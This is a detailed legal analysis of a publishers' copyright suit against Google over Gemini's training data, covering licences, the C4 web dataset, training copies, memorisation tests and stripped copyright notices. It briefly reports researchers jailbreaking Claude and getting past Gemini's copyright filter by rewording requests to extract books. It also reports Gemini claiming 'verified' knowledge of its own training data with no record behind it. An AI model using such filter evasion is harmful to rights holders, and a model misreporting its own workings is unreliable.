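The quotations probably first reached a court in California, where authors and artists asked Judge Lee in October 2025 to certify their classes. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification*, Weaver, Davis, Samra and colleagues (2025) wrote that Google had turned to "three primary sources" for high-quality content, but the names of the sources are redacted in the public version. The lawyers proposed one subclass for pirated books and two for books that Google acquired in other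 ways, which are also redacted.

Weaver and colleagues cite sworn testimony by "Gemini lead engineer Andrew Dai" beside a redacted passage, and in the New York complaint the publishers attribute the remark about deals to Gemini's lead engineer. The remark therefore probably comes from Dai's testimony, but the redactions make it impossible to check the wording.

The publishers do not seem to have had this material in January, when Hachette and Cengage asked to join the California case. *The shadowy allegations v. Google asserted by book authors, now publishers* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that their proposed complaint accused Google of downloading books from pirate sources and extracting them from behind paywalls. The post expresses doubt that Google would have needed a pirate library when it had scanned 40 million books itself, but admits that this is a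 hunch.

Six months later, copying from Google's own services had become the publishers' first claim. Google's lawyers say the publishers took their information about Google Books from discovery in California, but it is not clear how they obtained it. One ordinary explanation would be that a judge ordered a party to refile a document with fewer redactions, as judges sometimes do. The quotations seem to have first become public in the New York complaint, and the Association of American Publishers repeated several of them in its press release.

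### When breaking the terms infringes copyright

Even if the plaintiffs prove that Google copied their ebooks for AI and that its agreements did not allow this, they still have to show that Google infringed their copyright, because breaking the terms of a licence is sometimes only a breach of contract.

Whether a copyright owner can sue for infringement or only for breach of contract depends on what the licence allowed. If a photographer lets a magazine print a picture in its June issue and the magazine also prints it on T-shirts, the photographer can sue for infringement because the licence didn't cover the T-shirts. If the magazine prints the picture only in the June issue but pays late, the photographer can sue only for the money, because the magazine had permission for every copy.

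Courts have applied the distinction to software. In *Graham v. James* (1998), a publisher of CD-ROMs stopped paying a programmer and left out his copyright notice. The Second Circuit treated the payment and the notice as promises, so breaking them did not by itself make the licensed copies infringing. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that people who used a forbidden program to play *World of Warcraft* for them had broken the game's rules but had not infringed its copyright. The court explained that a licensee infringes only by going outside the licence in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying.

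Copying a book involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, so the dispute over Google's files will be about the scope of the licences. If a publisher gave Google the right to copy an ebook only to sell it, a copy made for AI training falls outside the grant. If the publisher gave Google a general right to copy and use the file, and Google separately promised to respect certain limits, the publisher may have only a contract claim.

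Showing that the agreements do not mention AI will not be enough. Publishers may have signed them years before anyone wanted ebooks for language models, and courts have ruled both ways on whether an old licence covers a new technology. In 1998, the Second Circuit held that Disney's 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in *Fantasia* covered home video. Three years later, a New York judge refused to stop a rival from selling ebooks of novels that Random House had the right to publish "in book form", because those words probably did not include ebooks.

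Training would be a bigger step than either of those. A person who buys *Fantasia* on video still watches *Fantasia*, and Disney still sells it. When Google trains a model on an ebook, it sells no copy and owes the publisher no share of a sale. Google would need much broader wording than permission to sell a book to cover training.

The publishers must prove that Google's copying fell outside its licences, although they do not carry the burden of proof on fair use. In the Second Circuit, the copyright owner has this burden when both sides agree that a licence exists and dispute only its scope. The publishers will therefore have to produce the agreements they have so far only described.

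A library that lends Google a book cannot license the author's copyright, so Google has to defend its library scans as fair use. Scholar may be an intermediate case. If Elsevier simply let Google's crawler in, a court would have to infer the terms from what both companies did and understood at the time. That history probably favours Elsevier, because the arrangement was meant to help people find its articles.

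The plaintiffs could have added a claim for breach of contract but did not. They may have wanted to avoid the clauses that, according to Google, require some of them to sue in California. A contract claim would also have made the case harder to run as a class action, because publishers may have signed different terms, and it would not have allowed the statutory damages available for infringement. But if a court decides that Google broke a contractual promise while staying within its licence, the plaintiffs will lose on those books unless the court lets them amend their complaint.

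### Google's answer

Google has not yet answered Count I in New York, but it has previewed its defence in California. In January 2026, Google (2026) confirmed its position that its access to AI training material and its use of that material were "legitimate, both as fair use and licensed as applicable". It said this while defending its expert witness, the economist Ryan Sullivan, whom the authors wanted to exclude. Sullivan had written that a company does no harm by failing to buy a licence for a fair use, because it would owe no fee. The same argument would be Google's most natural explanation of the engineer's remark about not doing deals for data it already has.

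At the February hearing, Google relied heavily on licences. Miller (2026) reported in *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* that Google's lawyers told Judge Lee it had acquired the books and images legitimately. According to Courthouse News Service, Kramer said Google's licences allowed it to develop and improve existing services with work that people had uploaded, without asking for consent again. He acknowledged the language was sweeping. Judge Lee said reading it had "set me on my heels".

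Kramer was talking about uploaded content in general. Google's ordinary terms of service have long let it use uploads to improve its services and develop new ones, and the 2012 version did so without mentioning machine learning. A book publisher's agreement is a separate contract and may have quite different terms. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) described a "vast trove" of licences across Google's platforms, so they may not all work the same way.

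The note in Google's own documents about "restrictive licenses for certain partner Books content" suggests that some agreements did not allow training, though the word "certain" suggests that others may have been less restrictive. Weaver and colleagues told Judge Lee that "there is no license for AI use", but most of the evidence they cited for this is redacted.

The publishers also excluded some works from their proposed classes because the owners had given Google express licences that covered its "artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies". So Google does write machine learning into contracts when it wants to be sure it has the right. The publishers can ask why Google would pay for such a clause if its older agreements already gave it permission. Google can answer that careful companies often pay for explicit permission even when they think they already have it.

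Google has another possible answer, though it doesn't fit well with what the company has said elsewhere. In the October 2025 joint letter in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Google objected that the authors were treating the acquisition of data "as a separate, actionable wrong divorced from training use". It argued that they had sued only over works it used to train its models. It contrasted their case with *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the authors had pleaded a broader theory that covered pirated books whether or not Anthropic trained on them.

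The publishers have now also pleaded a broader theory. Google can still argue that copying a file for possible use in training was a step towards a lawful purpose. But it can't easily argue that Count I merely repeats the California claim, because it told the California court that a claim over acquiring data was a different one.

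## Books found in web scrapes and on pirate sites

Count II concerns books and articles that Google collected from the open web. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs say Google downloaded web scrapes containing their works, some from pirate sites and some from behind paywalls.

Google's researchers described one such download in a paper, so Google can hardly dispute that it happened. The plaintiffs will have more trouble showing that the scrape contained their books. They quote internal Google documents to support Count I, but for this claim they rely mainly on Google's published papers and figures a newspaper published in 2023.

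### From a pirate site to a training set

Suppose someone uploads Turow's novel *Innocent* to Z-Library, a pirate library that offers more than 11 million books. The novel gets its own web page with the title, the author's name, perhaps a description, and a link to download it as a PDF or ebook file. One of Z-Library's sites was b-ok.org, until US authorities seized the address.

Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, then sends its crawler, CCBot, to the site. A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and saves what it finds. Common Crawl says CCBot processes about three billion pages in each cycle. Common Crawl saves the pages in permanent archive files and also produces smaller files that contain only the text extracted from each page's HTML, the code web pages are written in.

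Google comes in at the next step. Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, needed a large body of clean English to test ways of training language models. They downloaded Common Crawl's extracted text for April 2019. Common Crawl was producing about 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates, so the team cleaned it with automatic rules:

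- They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark.
- They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector was less than 99 per cent sure were in English.
- They dropped any page containing a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms.
- They dropped pages with placeholder text or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code, and removed lines that mentioned Javascript.
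- Where the same three sentences appeared more than once, they kept one copy.

About 750 gigabytes of text remained, which they named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4.

None of these rules checked who owned the text or whether a site had the right to publish it. The paper doesn't describe anyone choosing the sites, though the plaintiffs say Google "curated" C4, which could suggest that someone did. The paper's account may help Google answer the claim that it infringed deliberately, but not the claim that it infringed. The plaintiffs can still ask why a company that handles copyright complaints did not at least exclude well-known pirate sites.

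Google later included C4 in Infiniset, the training data for its 2021 model LaMDA. Google's paper on the model, *LaMDA* (2022), puts C4 at 12.5 per cent of the data. Half of Infiniset came from conversations on public forums. English Wikipedia and websites about programming supplied 12.5 per cent each, and other web pages made up the rest. The paper lists no separate collection of books.

A weakness in the plaintiffs' account of this route is that Z-Library distributes books as files, while the text Google downloaded came from HTML pages. If the site offered *Innocent* only as a file, Google would have received only the page about the novel. The plaintiffs allege that C4 contains "the text of books" from b-ok.org, but they don't quote any of that text.

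A book could still have reached C4 through one of the smaller sites that post novels as ordinary web pages, often a chapter at a time. Common Crawl could extract that text easily, but before March 2025 it cut off anything longer than about a million characters, according to a correction printed below *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). A typical novel would fit on one page under that limit, but a long textbook would not.

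The cleaning rules would also have affected some books more than others. Ordinary prose passes the punctuation test, but many thrillers for adults contain at least one word from the list of offensive terms, and a single such word would have removed the entire page. If several sites had posted the same novel, the rule against duplicates could have kept some passages from one site and other passages from another.

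### Checking the figures

The plaintiffs' main figures on C4 match those in an analysis that The Washington Post (2023) published that April. The newspaper ranked C4's websites by the number of tokens each supplied. Scribd, a subscription library, was third and b-ok.org was 190th. The US government had identified at least 27 other sites in C4 as markets for piracy and counterfeits. The copyright symbol appeared more than 200 million times in the dataset.

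The newspaper used a version of C4 that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had re-created, rather than Google's own copy, and counted the copyright symbols with a text search, according to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. Some of the institute's researchers had already audited the dataset in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which found that it held 365 million documents, one for each web address, and 156 billion tokens. The cleaning rules had removed about two thirds of the English documents in the original crawl. Google's patent website supplied more text than any other site, and the 25 largest sources included Wikipedia, newspapers, open-access journals and Scribd.

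C4 contained at most a tiny part of Z-Library, although the pirate library's site b-ok.org ranked 190th among the dataset's roughly 15 million websites. Storybench reports that the thousand largest sites supplied 8 per cent of the tokens. If the top 190 had supplied all of that 8 per cent in equal shares, b-ok.org would have contributed about 66 million tokens, enough for roughly 600 novels. The true figure is probably lower, and much of the text may have been book descriptions.

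Anthropic downloaded whole collections from pirate libraries, whereas the plaintiffs accuse Google only of downloading scrapes that included text from such sites. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's settlement with authors had won final approval.

The other figures are accurate but are weaker evidence than they seem. The government's list covers counterfeit goods as well as piracy, so some of the 27 sites may have had nothing to do with books. The copyright symbol appears at the foot of many ordinary web pages, and an owner can use it without registering the work, so a count of symbols can't show how many registered books and articles C4 contained.

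The plaintiffs also say that about 371 million of LaMDA's documents came from C4. They seem to have calculated this by taking 12.5 per cent of the 2.97 billion documents in Infiniset, but Google's paper does not say that its percentages count documents. The result is larger than the 365 million documents that Dodge and colleagues found in the whole of C4. Applying the percentage to Infiniset's 1.56 trillion words gives 195 billion words, which is also more than C4 held. The percentages may describe how often Google drew on each source during training, or Google may have used a larger version of C4. Either way, the paper confirms that Google trained LaMDA on C4.

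The plaintiffs could more simply have searched C4 for a sentence from *Innocent* or *The Wild Robot*, because researchers have published copies that anyone with enough computing power can search. The plaintiffs say that Z-Library holds all seventeen of their sample works, but they do not report finding any of them in C4. C4 cannot contain the ninth edition of Stewart's *Calculus*, the one they name, because Cengage published it in 2020, after the April 2019 crawl. C4 could still contain passages that Stewart carried over from an earlier edition, and Google could have copied the ninth edition in a later scrape.

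Finding a few chapters of a book in C4 would be enough for the plaintiffs to support a claim, because copying a substantial passage can infringe, subject to fair use. Unless they find that much, their allegation that C4 contained these particular works is an inference from its inclusion of pirate sites.

### Scribd and the paywall claim

Unlike Z-Library, Scribd pays publishers for the right to offer their books to subscribers. The plaintiffs say that Common Crawl copied their works from Scribd in breach of the site's terms, and that Google then copied them from Common Crawl.

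Scribd's high rank in C4 does not prove this. The site also hosts reports, coursework and other documents that its users upload, and the ranking does not separate them from licensed books. A visitor who has not paid may see only a description or short preview of a licensed book, and a crawler might get no more than that.

In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of news articles that readers normally pay for. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, AI developers including Google had been able to train on them. Common Crawl denies going behind paywalls. Skrenta, who runs it, replied on the day of *The Atlantic*'s report that its crawler does not log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions.

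Both accounts could be partly right. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it. A crawler that saves the page without running that code gets the whole article without breaking in. The plaintiffs cite this reporting to support their claim, but it concerned news sites, whose paywalls may work differently from the systems that protect ebooks on Scribd or articles on Elsevier's ScienceDirect.

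### From LaMDA to today's Gemini

The plaintiffs can describe LaMDA's data because Google published a list. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM said that books made up 13 per cent of that model's training text, but did not name them. The plaintiffs say that in early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT had alarmed Google's executives, the company's head of AI told staff to stop sharing such information. Google's December 2023 paper on Gemini listed web documents, books and code among the model's sources, but gave no proportions and named no datasets.

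The plaintiffs infer the rest from the little that is known. They say Google trained PaLM 2 on "nearly five times more text data" than the previous model. They present the figure as one Google disclosed, but it comes from a May 2023 CNBC report based on internal documents. In its paper, Google said only that the new body of text was significantly larger. The plaintiffs also point out that Google has described each version of Gemini as better than the last. Since better models generally need more and better text, the plaintiffs call it "probable" that each version had both.

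That is a reasonable argument that Gemini was trained on books and a great deal of web text, which Google's own papers confirm. It is a much weaker argument that today's Gemini was trained on C4 or on any particular pirate site. Google said in 2023 that it was using its own crawler to gather text for Bard and future models, so it had little need for a scrape that was already four years old. But nothing Google has published rules out that it kept using C4, or that its own crawler collected the same pirate pages again.

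Count II alleges that the download itself was unlawful, so for that count the plaintiffs do not need to connect C4 to today's Gemini, but they do need to know which scrapes Google downloaded. They allege that Google made new copies each time it took a Common Crawl dataset, but they can document only its download of the April 2019 scrape. The link to later models matters more for Count III, and Judge Lee's 2025 ruling in California suggests that a court may want evidence for each model.

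Google may also argue that the plaintiffs sued too late over C4. The Washington Post published its analysis, with a tool for looking up any website, more than three years before the New York suit. Google could say the publishers should have known by then that C4 contained text from b-ok.org and Scribd. The publishers could reply that a list of websites did not show which of their books Google had copied, and that the California case paused the deadline for owners in its proposed class.

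For now, the New York plaintiffs make their allegations about later scrapes on information and belief. Evidence from the California case might help them. The authors in that case have proposed a subclass for pirated books, which suggests that they may have found more than the public record shows.

### What publishers could block

The owner of a website can tell crawlers which pages to leave alone by posting a file called robots.txt. To keep Common Crawl out, the owner adds an instruction forbidding its crawler, CCBot, to visit any page. The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it, which Common Crawl says it does. According to Dark Visitors' *What Is CCBot?*, 22 per cent of the thousand most popular websites now block CCBot.

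Blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does not remove pages it has already copied. In the blog post *I for one welcome our Robot Overlords*, a site owner reports finding his own site in C4 even though his robots.txt file now excluded CCBot. He assumed that Common Crawl had copied his pages before he added the rule. Skrenta says Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, but the old files do not change. It also has no control over copies that Google or anyone else has already downloaded.

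In September 2023, Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that website owners can add to robots.txt to opt out of AI training. It has no crawler of its own. Google's usual crawler still collects the pages for search, but Google promises not to use them to train future Gemini models. The opt-out does not cover the AI-written answers in Google Search, which Google treats as part of search. The plaintiffs cite recent reports that Google ignored several publishers' instructions, but do not say which publishers or what the instructions were.

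These rules would not have kept Hachette's books out of C4 even if everyone had followed them. Google introduced its opt-out four years after it built the dataset. Hachette could have blocked CCBot from its own website, but not from b-ok.org, which Z-Library's operators controlled.

The controls also don't cover files that Google gets without a crawler, such as publishers' ebooks and library scans. Google Scholar does use a crawler, but Elsevier could not block it without losing the readers who come from Scholar, and Google has not made clear whether Google-Extended applies to articles collected for Scholar.

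In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada ruled that a writer had given Google an implied licence to store copies of his web pages because he knew how to prevent it and chose not to. Google could make a similar argument about text on a publisher's own site, but not about pirated copies, because the publisher had no way to opt out.

### The judgment against WeLib

Publishers can also sue the pirate sites. On 9 November 2026, Judge Victor Marrero, of the same New York court as Judge Preska, ordered a pirate library called WeLib to pay thirteen publishers $19.5 million. He awarded the legal maximum of $150,000 for each of 130 works. He also ordered the companies that manage WeLib's web addresses to disable them. The publishers included Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier, according to the Association of American Publishers' *Publishers Applaud Default Judgment Against WeLib Pirate Site*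 (2026).

The publishers may never collect the money, because nobody has identified WeLib's operators. Van der Sar reported in *Pirate Library WeLib Hit With $19.5m Default Judgment and Domain Takedown Order* that the site was still online the day after the judgment. It advertised 43 million books and 98 million articles. In May, another judge had awarded the same sum against Anna's Archive, a larger pirate library that is also still running.

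The publishers won by default because WeLib never responded. Judge Marrero signed their draft order unchanged, including its ban on distributing their works through the file-sharing system BitTorrent, which WeLib is not known to use. The judgment does not bind Google, and no one tested the evidence behind it. The judgment still supports the publishers' view that WeLib is an illegal source.

It may be less useful for proving what was in C4. The plaintiffs allege C4 contains pirated works from WeLib, but Van der Sar describes WeLib as a fairly new site built on code and books from Anna's Archive, which did not exist until 2022. The April 2019 crawl used for C4 cannot have collected those books from WeLib. The plaintiffs say WeLib was formerly PDF Drive, an older site, so they would have to find their works in C4's pages from PDF Drive.

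The publishers told the court that WeLib was offering AI developers high-speed access to its collection. They have not accused Google of accepting.

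## Copying during training and the removal of copyright notices

In Count III, the publishers allege that Google made new copies of their books and articles while training the Gemini models. In Count IV, they allege that Google removed the copyright notices from the text while preparing it.

Training a language model on a book means copying the book, so Google can hardly deny copying whatever it trained on. The publishers still have to show that Google trained on their works and, for Count IV, why the copyright notices disappeared.

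### How training copies a book

Suppose Google has a file of Turow's *Innocent* in storage. A computer loads the text into its working memory. Cleaning software then removes what the developers do not want and saves the rest.

Next, a program called a tokeniser turns the text into numbers. It might split the sentence "The jury returned its verdict." into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so the sentence becomes a list of six numbers. A rare word such as "unindicted" would probably become several tokens.

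Training then uses these lists. Given "The jury returned its", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives "verdict" 20 per cent, the training software scores the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. A probability of 100 per cent would give an error of zero. The software calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, averages the results over a large batch of passages, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error. The next time, the model might give "verdict" 21 per cent, for an error of 1.56.

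Most passages leave no recognisable trace in the model, because thousands of books mention juries and verdicts. But if the same passage turns up often enough, training can make each of its words so probable that the model will reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

US law treats an object as a copy if it holds a work for more than a passing moment and people can read the work from it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". The cleaned text that Google saves fits that definition. The list of token numbers almost certainly does too, because a computer can turn it back into the novel. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs also quote the US Patent and Trademark Office, which said that training "almost by definition" reproduces entire works or substantial parts.

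Whether text in working memory counts as a copy is a closer question. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that loading a program into memory makes a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a cable company had not copied the programmes passing through one of its buffers, since no piece of data stayed there longer than 1.2 seconds. Google could make the same argument about tokens that spend a fraction of a second on a chip, but this would help it little because it has to store the training set somewhere throughout training.

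According to the plaintiffs, Google repeats this whole process for each new version of Gemini. It may not repeat every step, since developers can reuse a tokenised dataset if the vocabulary has not changed. But each training run involves some new copying, and each new infringement has its own three-year deadline for suing. Even if the publishers are too late to sue over Google's 2019 download of web text, they can still sue over a model that Google trained on the same text last year.

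They would need evidence about that model, and judges in Northern California have differed in how much they demand. Judge Lee dismissed the authors' claims over ten Google models because the authors had not connected their works to those models. In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar let authors sue Nvidia over both a model they had named and "unidentified models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). Those authors had plausibly alleged that Nvidia trained the named model on a dataset containing their books. The publishers likewise allege that C4, which Google used to train LaMDA, contains their works, but they do not report finding any of their sample works in it.

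### Gemini's account of its own training

The plaintiffs try to fill this gap with Gemini's own output. They describe an exchange about *The Fifth Season*, a novel by N. K. Jemisin that the plaintiff Hachette Book Group publishes. In the exchange, Gemini produced plot details and quotations, then generated an answer that attributed them to its "internal training data" and described that data as including the novel's content. The plaintiffs also quote a reference to "the full text or sufficient extracts" of the book from Gemini 3's "Thinking" mode, which shows users an account of how the model reached an answer.

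The model's answer is weak evidence that Google trained on this book. A language model has no list of its training documents to look up, so when someone asks what it trained on, it generates a likely answer. Many people have written that AI companies train on books, so "yes" is a likely answer whether or not Google used this one. The "Thinking" text contains the word "verified", but the model had no record to check.

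The plaintiffs don't quote the question that produced the answer. The "Thinking" text mentions a definite "yes", so the user probably asked a yes-or-no question and may have suggested the answer. The phrase "or sufficient extracts" also qualifies the answer considerably. *The Fifth Season* won a Hugo Award, and reviews, study guides and fan sites could have supplied its plot, invented vocabulary and best-known lines. Gemini could have generated the same answer if Google had trained it on those pages and never copied the novel.

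The plaintiffs do not report asking Gemini the same question about a novel published after its training ended. If it gave the same confident answer, its answer about Jemisin would be worthless as evidence.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

A better method is to see whether the model can reproduce a long passage of the book, which researchers call extraction. They generally look for a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). A short match may be a coincidence, since anyone might write that a jury returned its verdict.

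Long matches are unlikely to occur by chance because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If a model gave each correct token a 50 per cent chance, it would produce 50 of them in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts. If it had memorised the passage and gave each token a 99 per cent chance, it would produce all 50 about 60 per cent of the time.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) used a stricter test on four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran it in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to continue without giving it any more of the text.

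They then compared the output with the book. Their software joined matching stretches separated by only a few different words, then discarded any that still had fewer than 100 matching words. The score was the number of remaining matching words divided by the length of the book.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about three quarters of the first Harry Potter novel. Ahmed and colleagues give a score of 76.8 per cent, although they list 60,974 matching words out of 82,382 in their detailed results, which is 74.0 per cent. The longest near-verbatim stretch was 9,070 words, and the run cost $2.44. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.8 per cent on the same book, but only after the researchers used a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also with a jailbreak, stopped at the end of the first chapter and scored 4.0 per cent.

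Gemini complied without a jailbreak, although in early trials Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off the output. The researchers got past the filter by changing their settings and the wording of their requests.

Gemini's scores for the other books were far lower. The researchers recovered 5.9 per cent of *1984*, 5.2 per cent of *The Hobbit*, 1.0 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and nothing from *The Da Vinci Code*. Most of these books are very famous, and the researchers chose them largely because Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, so an ordinary book would probably score lower. But the researchers had picked Gemini's settings by experimenting with Harry Potter, and other settings sometimes worked better for other books.

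They also tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the four to have trained on it, and none could continue it. The publishers' exchange about *The Fifth Season* includes no comparable check.

A low score does not show that Google left a book out of Gemini's training data. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is out of copyright and free on many websites, so Gemini almost certainly trained on it, but the researchers recovered only 2.4 per cent of the book.

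### A disputed study with higher figures

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports much more memorisation, but the publishers would be unwise to rely on its main figures. The researchers gave three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, some extra training, known as fine-tuning. They then had the models expand plot summaries into prose in an author's style, and compared the results with the text of 81 copyrighted books. They reported that a model could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 per cent of a book.

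Cooper argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. It counts any match of five words or more, and the summaries in the prompts may already contain phrases from the book. It also pools the output of many attempts. A book split into 300 excerpts would produce 30,000, with about a hundred times as much text as the book itself, so some short phrases are bound to match. The researchers ran no control to show how many.

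Cooper also co-wrote the rival study, but anyone can check these criticisms against the published method. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real. Cooper made the criticisms public partly because plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about using the paper in court.

### What memorisation can prove

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage, the passage was in its training data. By that standard, Hachette Book Group and the other publishers have good evidence for one of their own works. A passage they quote from Gemini matches more than 80 consecutive words of Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*. They could run a proper extraction test on all seventeen of their sample works, none of which Ahmed and colleagues tried.

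Even a perfect extraction result would not show where Google got Mankiw's words. They could have come from an ebook, a library scan, a pirate site or a lecturer's web page. Extraction can therefore support Count III without helping much with Counts I and II, which depend on where Google got its copies. It also proves nothing about the rest of the book or the thousands of other books in the proposed class. For those, the publishers will need to search Google's training data directly, which they can ask to do in discovery.

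Extraction also doesn't settle whether the copying was lawful or whether anyone lost a sale because of it. But it could be stronger evidence than earlier plaintiffs offered. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the 2025 rulings on Anthropic and Meta, neither group of plaintiffs had shown that a model could output substantial parts of their books.

Some legal scholars think a finished model can itself be a copy of the books it has memorised. A German court agreed in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, which has appealed. The publishers do not make this argument in Count III, which concerns the copies Google made while developing the model. They may want to use it later, because they have asked the court to order Google to destroy its infringing copies.

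### What the law on notices requires

Count IV rests on section 1202(b) of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998. Crouch (2024), in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, explains that copyright management information (CMI) includes titles, names, copyright notices and terms of use. In a novel, most of this information is on the title page and the copyright page. Crouch considers claims under this section among the weakest that copyright owners have brought against AI companies.

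The main difficulty is proving that the defendant removed the information intentionally and had at least reason to know that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement (statute quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). For example, an assistant who leaves the copyright page out of a photocopied book to save paper does so intentionally, but breaks this law only if they have reason to know that the omission would help someone infringe the copyright or hide the infringement.

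### Cleaning or concealment

Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs say that Google removed copyright notices "systematically" to hide what it had trained on. A model trained on text without these notices is less likely to generate them, so its users are less likely to realise that a passage came from a protected book.

Removing copyright notices may well have had the effect the plaintiffs allege, but they have little evidence that this was its purpose. They quote an early AI developer at Google who predicted that competition might cause the company to bypass "responsibility and ethical practice". They also note that Google stopped naming its data sources in 2023. This suggests that Google wanted to keep its training data private, but it has nothing to do with copyright pages. The plaintiffs don't quote anyone at Google telling someone to remove a notice.

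Google can argue instead that developers remove repetitive text because a model gains almost nothing from reading "All rights reserved" repeatedly. The rules that Google's researchers used to filter C4, the web dataset at the centre of Count II, show how notices can be removed without anyone thinking about copyright. One rule deleted lines that lacked closing punctuation, so it would have deleted "Copyright © 2010 by Jane Smith" but kept "All rights reserved." because of the full stop. Another deleted any line containing "terms of use". Terms of use can count as CMI, but the researchers were trying to remove the standard notices on web pages.

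The plaintiffs' evidence about the C4 dataset makes it harder to believe that Google systematically removed copyright notices, because Google left in the 200 million copyright symbols they cite. The plaintiffs may have a stronger claim about ebooks and library scans if they can find a Google tool that looked for copyright pages and cut them out.

The plaintiffs will also have to show that their works carried copyright management information (CMI) when Google first copied them. They allege that they did, but a pirate may have removed the CMI from some copies before Google downloaded them.

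A further problem is that training software often splits a book into shorter passages, and a passage from the middle of a chapter never had its own notice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, held that leaving CMI off newly created images is not "removal", according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Flores v. AMH Creekside*. Google could argue the same about passages, though the decision would not bind a court in New York or California.

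### Who can sue over a missing notice

Two judges in New York disagreed about whether plaintiffs in AI training cases could sue over missing copyright management information (CMI). A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. Two news companies, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for stripping CMI from their articles. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports that Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 for lack of standing. According to Debevoise's *Journalists' Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024), the companies could not allege that ChatGPT had reproduced their work without CMI. Judge McMahon held that using an article as training data was not, by itself, the harm Congress had in mind.

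Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Intercept v. OpenAI*. According to Loeb & Loeb (2025), he thought the injury was the kind copyright owners have always sued over, and he let the removal claim against OpenAI go ahead. He dismissed the claims against Microsoft and a separate claim that OpenAI had distributed the articles without CMI.

Other judges have mostly sided with Judge Rakoff. Raw Story asked the court to reconsider, saying that every other group of plaintiffs in the combined OpenAI cases had survived the same challenge, but Judge Sidney Stein refused in June 2025. That December, according to Sookman (2025), he confirmed in a case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis that a claim for intentional removal can survive an early motion to dismiss.

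Raw Story appealed to the Second Circuit, whose decision will bind Judge Preska. Keller (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* that, at the hearing on 18 March 2026, an appeal judge expressed surprise that OpenAI's lawyer could not say whether its system had copied the articles. The court had not ruled by mid-August.

This appeal poses less risk to the publishers than to Raw Story. The publishers are also suing for infringement, which is a recognised injury, and they can cite Mankiw's paragraphs, which Gemini produced without naming him or Cengage.

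### The claim against Meta

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the authors had standing. He rejected their argument that removing copyright management information had helped Meta infringe by making their books better training data, because better data does not make infringement any easier.

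Judge Chhabria did let the plaintiffs suing Meta argue that it had removed copyright management information (CMI) to conceal infringement. They had alleged that Meta knew its Llama models were prone to reproducing CMI if it was in the training data, and that Meta had taken other steps to stop Llama from revealing its sources. He called the inference reasonable, "if not particularly strong". The New York publishers make almost the same argument about Gemini, but they don't make a comparable allegation about what Google knew.

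The authors lost the claim in June 2025, after Judge Chhabria ruled on the evidence before him that Meta's copying was fair use. He reasoned in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta had no infringement to conceal, because fair use is not infringement. A federal judge in New Jersey had taken the opposite view in 2015. Judge Chhabria thought it made no sense for Congress to permit the copying and then punish the copier for removing "some boilerplate".

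If other judges follow him, a fair use win for Google would also defeat most of Count IV. If a court found that the training was fair use but that taking ebooks from Google Play Books was not, the publishers could still argue that Google removed the notices to hide where it got the books.

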